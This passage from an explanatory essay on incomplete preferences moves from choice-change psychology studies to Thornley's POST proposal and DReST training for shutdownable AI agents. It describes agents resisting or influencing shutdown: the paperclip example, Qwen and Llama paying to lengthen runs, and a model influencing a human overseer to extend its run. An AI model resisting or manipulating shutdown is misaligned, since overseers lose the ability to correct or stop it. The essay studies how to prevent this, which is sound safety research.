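Another method is to mislead people about what they chose. In Johansson et al. (2013), a study of "choice blindness", people chose between two photographs of faces and the experimenter secretly handed them the one they had rejected. Many didn't notice, and they later tended to favour the face they wrongly believed they had chosen. Their original preference can't explain this.

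*Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 studies that avoided the flaw, with 2,191 participants. It found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.49, and no sign that publication bias explained it. If two groups' scores followed bell curves that far apart, a random member of the higher group would outscore a random member of the lower group about 61% of the time.

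The effect may not carry over to choices with money at stake. *Does choice change preferences* reports a large preregistered online experiment that in effect randomised people's first choices, so that those choices did not depend on their preferences. The researchers then tested whether people later picked the same options more often, and found no such effect for gambles with real payoffs.

Preferences may change because people refine their valuations while deliberating, before the act of choosing could have any effect. Lee and Holyoak (2024) treat the change as a kind of "coherence shift", in which people's evaluations come to fit together as they decide. Deliberation can't explain the blind-choice results, where people have nothing to deliberate about, but it could account for part of the effect in ordinary choices. This possibility also makes the experiments weak evidence for Chang's view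 that an act of will creates the new preference.

A change in ratings also doesn't show that a gap has closed. The experimenters don't first improve one option slightly to see whether people then prefer it, so two items with equal ratings may simply be tied. A change large enough to break a tie may be too small to close a gap. In the career example, skydiving scores six points lower than accounting on security, so choosing skydiving would have to raise its scores by at least six points to close the gap.

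### Whether people uncover preferences or make them up

The first choice might matter more than later ones. In 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students whether they would buy various products at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then asked for the most they would pay. Students with the highest numbers would pay about $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those with the lowest would pay about $16. Yet nearly all the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball, and a rare wine more than an ordinary one.

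Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec called this "coherent arbitrariness". An accidental starting point influences the first valuation, and people then keep later valuations in line with it. An observer who saw only one student's prices would find them orderly and might assume they reflected a settled preference. Gaps could be filled in a similar way, so two people with the same gap could fill it in differently because they happened to receive different first offers.

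But the students were naming prices, and an irrelevant number might also sway someone who has a complete ranking but is unsure what a keyboard costs. The effect is also less robust than it first appeared. In 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found only very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for gambles.

The economist Charles Plott takes the opposite view. His "discovered preference hypothesis" of 1996 is that people have underlying preferences but need practice, feedback and incentives to act on them. On this view, people's early choices are impulsive and inconsistent, and gradually come to reflect their underlying preferences as they gain experience.

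On both views, choices should become more orderly with practice, so greater consistency doesn't show which is right. The views differ on whether the starting point should keep its influence. If people uncover existing preferences, groups with different starting points should converge. Ariely and his co-authors tested this by asking people how much they would need to be paid to listen to annoying noises. People who had first considered a higher price continued to ask for more than those who had first considered a lower one, and the groups didn't converge over repeated trials.

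In the headset experiments, the odds of an inconsistent choice fell by about 5% with each new menu among people who had to choose every time. People who could defer showed no clear improvement, and they didn't defer less as the session went on. Costa-Gomes and colleagues suggest that people who had to choose may have learned their preferences through introspection, since they received no new information during this part of the experiment.

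That fits Plott's view, but people may instead have remembered their earlier answers and stuck to them, or adopted a simple rule such as always taking the best-known brand. The stable rate of deferral is more informative about gaps, because it suggests that repeated choices didn't steadily fill them when people were free to leave them open, at least within a single session.

People don't always make the same choice when they face the same question again. Nielsen and Rigotti cite an experiment by Agranov and Ortoleva in which about 70% of participants gave different answers to repetitions of one question. If a single choice reliably created a strong preference, we would expect participants to stick with their first answer. But some may have varied their answers on purpose because they liked the randomness.

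Evidence from real markets is similarly hard to interpret. John List reported in 2003 that inexperienced visitors to a sports-card show seldom swapped an item they had just been given for another of similar value, while professional dealers swapped nearly half the time. Experience may have weakened the dealers' tendency to keep what they had. That doesn't mean they had filled in any gaps, because someone with a gap between two items can also swap them freely.

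### Testing the same gap before and after a choice

A more direct approach is to find a gap, have the person choose, and then test for the gap again. Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer designed an experiment in 2006 that comes close to this. As Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe it, people could commit to a gamble, commit to a sum of money, or keep both options open for a week. Anyone who committed got a slightly better version of the option they chose. If someone turned down both improved options to keep the originals open, the researchers inferred that she had a gap between the originals. She might then have to choose between them a week later.

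Someone without a preferential gap could also keep both options open because she expects her tastes to change during the week. To find out whether choosing closed the gap, the researchers would have had to repeat the test after people chose.

Suppose a person can't rank a gamble against a sum of money, even when the experimenter adds a dollar to either one. She then chooses the gamble. If she later says she prefers the gamble even to the money plus a dollar, her preferential gap has probably closed. If she still says she doesn't know which she prefers, the gap is still open, even if she would choose the gamble again.

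The experiment would also need a comparison group that takes both tests without making a choice in between. Chen and Risen's criticism applies too, because the person may have slightly preferred the gamble all along and answered the first test imprecisely. The comparison group would show how often people's answers change for that reason or because they had more time to think.

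## What artificial agents show

Researchers can copy an artificial agent, give all the copies the same choice thousands of times, control what they remember, and try to build a preferential gap into them on purpose. They can't do these things with a person. Thornley's shutdown proposal gave researchers a reason to try building gaps, and he and several co-authors have since trained agents to have them and measured the results.

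### A gap about when to shut down

Thornley worries that an AI system with the wrong goals would resist shutdown, because it could usually achieve more by running for longer. Under some further assumptions, an agent with complete preferences will rarely lack a preference about when it shuts down. Even if it values a short run and a long one equally, the smallest improvement to either gives it a reason to seek or resist shutdown. If the agent instead has a preferential gap between the two runs, a small improvement to one need not make the agent prefer it.

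In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) sets out the current version of the proposal, in which the agent should have "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST). A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, up to shutdown. The agent may rank trajectories of the same length however it likes, but it never prefers one trajectory to another of a different length, however much better one of them becomes. This differs from the career example, where a $60,000 raise closes the gap.

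In one of Thornley's examples, an agent cares only about making paperclips. It can allow shutdown, or give up one paperclip to make a late shutdown more likely.

| Choice | If shutdown is early | If shutdown is late | Average paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

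An agent that maximises the average number of paperclips will resist shutdown. Thornley wants an agent that compares allowing shutdown with resisting it separately for each shutdown time. Allowing shutdown gives the agent one more paperclip than resisting does, whether shutdown is early or late, so it allows shutdown. He calls this Neutrality, meaning that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between trajectory lengths.

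POST alone doesn't imply Neutrality. In the model with several utility functions, one function might add 10 points for a late shutdown and another might subtract 10. The first scores allowing shutdown at 2.2 and resisting it at 10.8, while the second scores them at 0.2 and -7.2. The agent would then have a preferential gap between allowing and resisting shutdown, and might do either.

Thornley therefore adds the condition that an agent with no preference between some outcomes should prefer not to spend resources on changing their probabilities. For example, someone who is happy to pick her ice cream flavour by spinning a wheel wouldn't bribe the shop assistant to bias it. Thornley expects agents to learn this in training, because such spending is wasteful. Researchers can test this prediction on trained agents.

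Thornley argues that picking randomly between trajectory lengths wouldn't make an agent resist shutdown at random. In the real world, he says, every action leaves some chance of each shutdown time, so a competent agent never chooses between fixed lengths. Under his conditions, the agent maximises expected utility as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when shutdown happens. Its choices could then fit a complete ranking of the available actions, even though it kept its preferential gap between short and long trajectories. The gap would show only in its refusal to give up anything to influence the timing.

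The agent might still prevent shutdown by accident. Thornley imagines one that builds a paperclip factory on top of its only shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. He suggests giving people several ways to shut the agent down.

### A reward for varying the choice

Thornley and his co-authors define preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference if it would choose randomly between them. To give an agent the preferential gap they want, they need to train it to choose randomly between trajectory lengths but reliably take the best trajectory of the length it chooses.

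Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards, tends to remove such randomness. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) trained simple agents on small boards called gridworlds, where an agent moves one square at a time and collects coins. On the main example board, the game ends after four moves unless the agent steps on a button that adds four more. The agents moved in random directions at first, but when the researchers rewarded them only for coins, they learned to press the button almost every time and collect the most valuable coin.

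The alternative is a reward called DReST, short for "Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories". The agent plays the same board for a series of rounds. In round *i*, a coin of value *c* earns it

λ^(*N* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

Here *N* is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose a trajectory of the same length, *k* is the number of lengths available, and *m* is the most coin value it could collect at the length it chose. The researchers set the constant λ, which lies between 0 and 1, to 0.9.

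Suppose there are two lengths and the agent has chosen the long game ten times in a row. In round 11, (*i* − 1)/*k* is 5. For the long game, *N* is 10, so the reward multiplier is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. For the short game, *N* is 0, so the multiplier is 0.9⁻⁵, or about 1.69, which is almost three times as large.

The agent can't exploit this by alternating between lengths, because it can't tell which round it is in or remember what it chose before. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and then collect as much as possible.

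The DReST reward helps keep choices from turning into preferences. Under an ordinary reward, an action that gets a slightly higher reward becomes gradually more likely, until the agent hardly does anything else. Under DReST, the more often the agent repeats a length, the less reward it gets for that length. The lack of memory also matters, because keeping records closed gaps for the job-seekers Rosa and Ben, and DReST training withholds that kind of record from the agent.

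The researchers measured neutrality with Shannon entropy, which is 0 if the agent always chooses the same length and 1 if it splits its choices evenly between two. They measured usefulness as the share of the coin value available at the chosen length that the agent collects. They trained ten agents with each reward, for 131,072 rounds each.

| Reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Coins only | 0.20 | 0.94 |
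| DReST | 0.99 | 0.90 |

A neutrality score of 0.20 corresponds to choosing one length about 97% of the time.

Dividing by *m* makes the best short trajectory and the best long one equally rewarding before the discount, so an even split could reflect a learned tie instead of a gap. Thornley and colleagues therefore ran another test without the division, keeping one coin's value at 1 and varying the other's from 0.01 to 100. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 when the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10, so the mixing doesn't depend on an exact tie. But 0.5 is a lenient threshold, since even an agent that chooses one length 89% of the time reaches it.

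The researchers also looked for the sweetening pattern. On one board, agents always took a two-point coin over a one-point coin in the long game, but chose randomly between the two-point coin in the long game and a one-point coin in the short game. On another board, agents chose randomly between one-point coins in the long and short games. An agent that did all this would have a preferential gap. But the researchers trained separate agents for each board, so no single agent showed the whole pattern. They expect that one agent trained on both boards would show it.

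### Language models that learn not to pay

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, used two standard learning algorithms to train neural-network agents, each on many boards, and tested them on new ones. The DReST agents scored 0.75 and 0.77 on neutrality, and 0.74 on usefulness with both algorithms. To the researchers' surprise, this was 11% and 18% more useful than agents rewarded only for coins. The coins-only agents did better on the training boards, so the researchers suspect that DReST's randomness prevents overfitting to those boards.

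They also trained two fairly small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 written problems. Each problem offered a better and a worse short trajectory, and a better and a worse long one. Before training, Qwen gave the long trajectories an average probability of 99.5%, and Llama gave them 78.9%. After training, the figures on new tasks were 48.7% and 50.2%. Both models almost never picked the worse option of either length, so the training hadn't just made their choices more random.

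The next, more demanding test used 500 new problems in which the models could make a longer run more likely by accepting a lower score at each trajectory length. As in the paperclip example, doing so raised the expected score.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying | 62.0% | 29.7% | 41.8% | 22.7% |
| Problems where paying was the likeliest choice | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0.0% |

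The training problems contained no gambles, so this supports Thornley's prediction that agents trained to choose randomly between lengths will be less willing to pay to influence them. But Neutrality requires that an agent *never* pays. A model that picks options in proportion to their probabilities and pays 22.7% of the time has about a 92% chance of paying at least once in ten independent opportunities. The same model would almost never pay if it always took its most likely option.

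An agent might also refuse to accept a lower score to influence shutdown because it is generally reluctant to interfere with shutdown. Cullen and colleagues checked this with problems in which influencing shutdown improved the score at every length, so even a neutral agent should do it. Qwen favoured influencing shutdown in these problems and was close to indifferent when doing so didn't affect the score. Llama became reluctant to influence shutdown in both cases. Qwen's behaviour is therefore better evidence of a preferential gap than Llama's, although Llama accepted a lower score less often in the main test.

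*Towards Shutdownable Agents* also reports an earlier experiment on a smaller Llama model, which could gain a longer run by influencing a human overseer. Training reduced how often it did so from 91% to 47%.

The models' even splits could reflect indifference, but a complete ranking is unlikely to produce ties across hundreds of different problems. A more direct check would be to offer a model only the worse long trajectory and the better short one. A model that had been indifferent between the better long trajectory and the better short one should now always choose the short one. A model that still chose randomly would have a preferential gap.

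### Why training might fill the gaps

The contract argument assumes that agents trade without looking ahead but plan carefully when they decide whether to complete their preferences. *Why not subagents* acknowledges that this is odd and suggests that a designer, evolution or a training algorithm could supply the foresight. The agent itself then needs no reason to change. For example, the reward made the coins-only agents favour long games without any of them deciding to.

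DReST shows that a designer can choose a reward that has the opposite effect. Whether developers would use one depends partly on how much performance they would lose. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that they would lose a lot. In his example, an agent can press a button to extend a game from two moves to five and collect more coins, but a neutral agent presses it only half the time. If the long game yields two coins and the short game one, the neutral agent averages 1.5 coins, while an agent that always presses the button gets 2. Yet both get full marks for usefulness, because the measure compares the coins an agent collects only with those available in a game of the length it chose.

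Thorstad points out that the loss can grow without limit as the long game becomes more valuable. But with two lengths and an even split, it cannot exceed half the value available at the better length. A developer who judges agents by total output would still notice the loss and could remove it by training the agent to prefer longer runs.

Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a tax-dodger who reasons that she will be better off not paying whether or not she goes to jail, ignoring the fact that not paying makes jail more likely. The purpose of Thornley's design is to make the agent ignore its influence over shutdown. He also argues that real agents choose between gambles, so they needn't pick run lengths at random and can still be useful. That reduces the loss of usefulness but doesn't remove it, because a neutral agent will still refuse to give anything up for a longer run when the extra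 time would be worth the sacrifice. Cullen and colleagues plan to test how useful neutral agents are by ordinary standards.

Developers may also doubt that their agents need preferential gaps. Thorstad notes that his dog wants to eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. An AI system that cares about human preferences might likewise want to continue until someone asks it to stop. Thornley intends POST as a safeguard in case training fails to produce such a system.

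Another argument is that an agent with gaps will find some way to settle them. One commenter suggested that even an agent with infinitely many gaps would need only a simple tie-breaking rule to have complete preferences, and that the choice of rule is unlikely to change its behaviour much. Another thought that an advanced system would reflect on which option was more valuable, and that learned habits would settle any remaining gaps. It seemed unnatural to this commenter for a system to pick randomly between A and B, and between A+ and B, but always take A+ over A.

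The experiments show that training can produce at least the random-choice part of this pattern, though Qwen's 99.5% preference for long trajectories suggests that random choice isn't the default. The tie-breaking rule matters a great deal for shutdown, because a rule that favours longer runs and one that favours shorter runs could lead to opposite behaviour at the shutdown button.

But an agent that habitually chooses the longer run may not be willing to give up anything for it. Its habit would then be harmless, yet it would still score 0 on neutrality. Testing whether an agent will give something up for a longer run is therefore closer to what Thornley needs for shutdown.

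Complete preferences may also be simpler to learn, so training may favour them if it favours simple solutions. The coins-only agent can rank every outcome on one scale, while a POST agent needs a separate ranking for each length and a way to randomise between lengths. One commenter claimed that for any capable agent with gaps, someone could construct a similarly powerful agent without them, often a simpler one.

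Thornley thinks POST is simple in the respects that matter, because it doesn't depend on what people want or on how the agent ranks trajectories of the same length. Trainers can also easily observe how long a trajectory lasted, so they are unlikely to reward the wrong thing. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts that such conditions are simple for an AI system to learn, in an exchange on *All of EJT's Comments + Replies*, a page that collects Thornley's forum discussions. He thinks they are unnatural for most AI systems and would have to generalise extremely far beyond training. He asks whether anyone would expect to instil them in humans by selective breeding.

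The language-model results give each of them some support. The even split carried over almost perfectly to new tasks in the same format. When the problems involved gambles instead of fixed outcomes, training only roughly halved the probability of paying, and Llama learned something broader than the researchers intended.

Even if an agent keeps its own gaps, it might build other agents without them. Max Harms, another participant in the forum discussions, argues that money-maximisers are easier to build than agents with incomplete preferences. Thornley replies that an artificial agent could copy itself even more easily, and that exact copies would keep its gaps. To make copies that had its abilities but not its gaps, the agent would probably have to train them, and it would then face its own problem of getting them to do what it wants.

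Qwen and Llama provide evidence about change within a single model, but they changed towards a gap during training, and the experiment doesn't show how long that gap would last. Researchers could find out by retraining a neutral model with an ordinary reward, measuring how quickly it begins to favour one length, and then testing whether it will give up something to get that length.

### Whether larger language models have fewer gaps

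In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) studied the preferences that language models already have by asking them to compare descriptions of states of the world. As a rough measure of completeness, they checked whether models became less indifferent across varied comparisons and answered consistently when the wording changed. Larger models were more decisive, which the researchers interpret as a sign of emerging completeness, though they acknowledge that decisive answers could still form a random pattern.

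They therefore sampled groups of three options and looked for cycles. Cycles were rarer in larger models and fell below 1% in the largest. Three independent coin tosses would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, so those models' choices were far from random. A single utility function also predicted larger models' choices more accurately than smaller models' choices.

However, a complete ranking can contain any number of ties, so a less indifferent model doesn't necessarily have more complete preferences. A model with gaps can also look decisive if it settles them consistently. In the career example, if an agent went by security whenever its two utility functions disagreed, its choices would never form a cycle, and one utility function would predict them all. *Utility Engineering* is therefore good evidence that larger models choose more consistently, but weaker evidence that they have fewer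 gaps.

A sweetening test could help distinguish a preferential gap from indifference. Suppose a model splits evenly between A and B, but picks A+, a slightly improved version of A, over A 95% of the time. A common statistical account of noisy choice assumes that each option has a fixed utility and that every comparison is equally noisy. On that account, A and B have the same utility, so the model should also pick A+ over B 95% of the time. If it still splits evenly between A+ and B, a gap is a more natural explanation. The test isn't conclusive, because comparisons between very different options may be noisier than comparisons between two versions of one option. Researchers could then test whether the model would give anything up to get A+ instead of B.

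The trend in *Utility Engineering* also comes from comparing separate models, which may differ in training as well as size. The larger models' greater consistency doesn't show that any model began with gaps and filled them.

A model's choices can fill its gaps only if they affect what it does later. Choosing doesn't normally change a language model's parameters, so the model starts a new conversation with no trace of its earlier choices unless someone supplies a record. Researchers can use this to run a cleaner version of the free-choice experiment. One copy of a model could rate two options before and after choosing between them, another could rate them twice without choosing, and a third could receive a false record saying it had chosen the other option.

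If the ratings followed the recorded choice whether or not the record was accurate, the record would be changing them. The researchers could then slightly improve the rejected option to test whether a gap had closed, and repeat the test in a new conversation without the record. If the original pattern returned, the gap would have closed only while the record was present. Training the model on its own past choices could make the change last longer, since that would alter its parameters.
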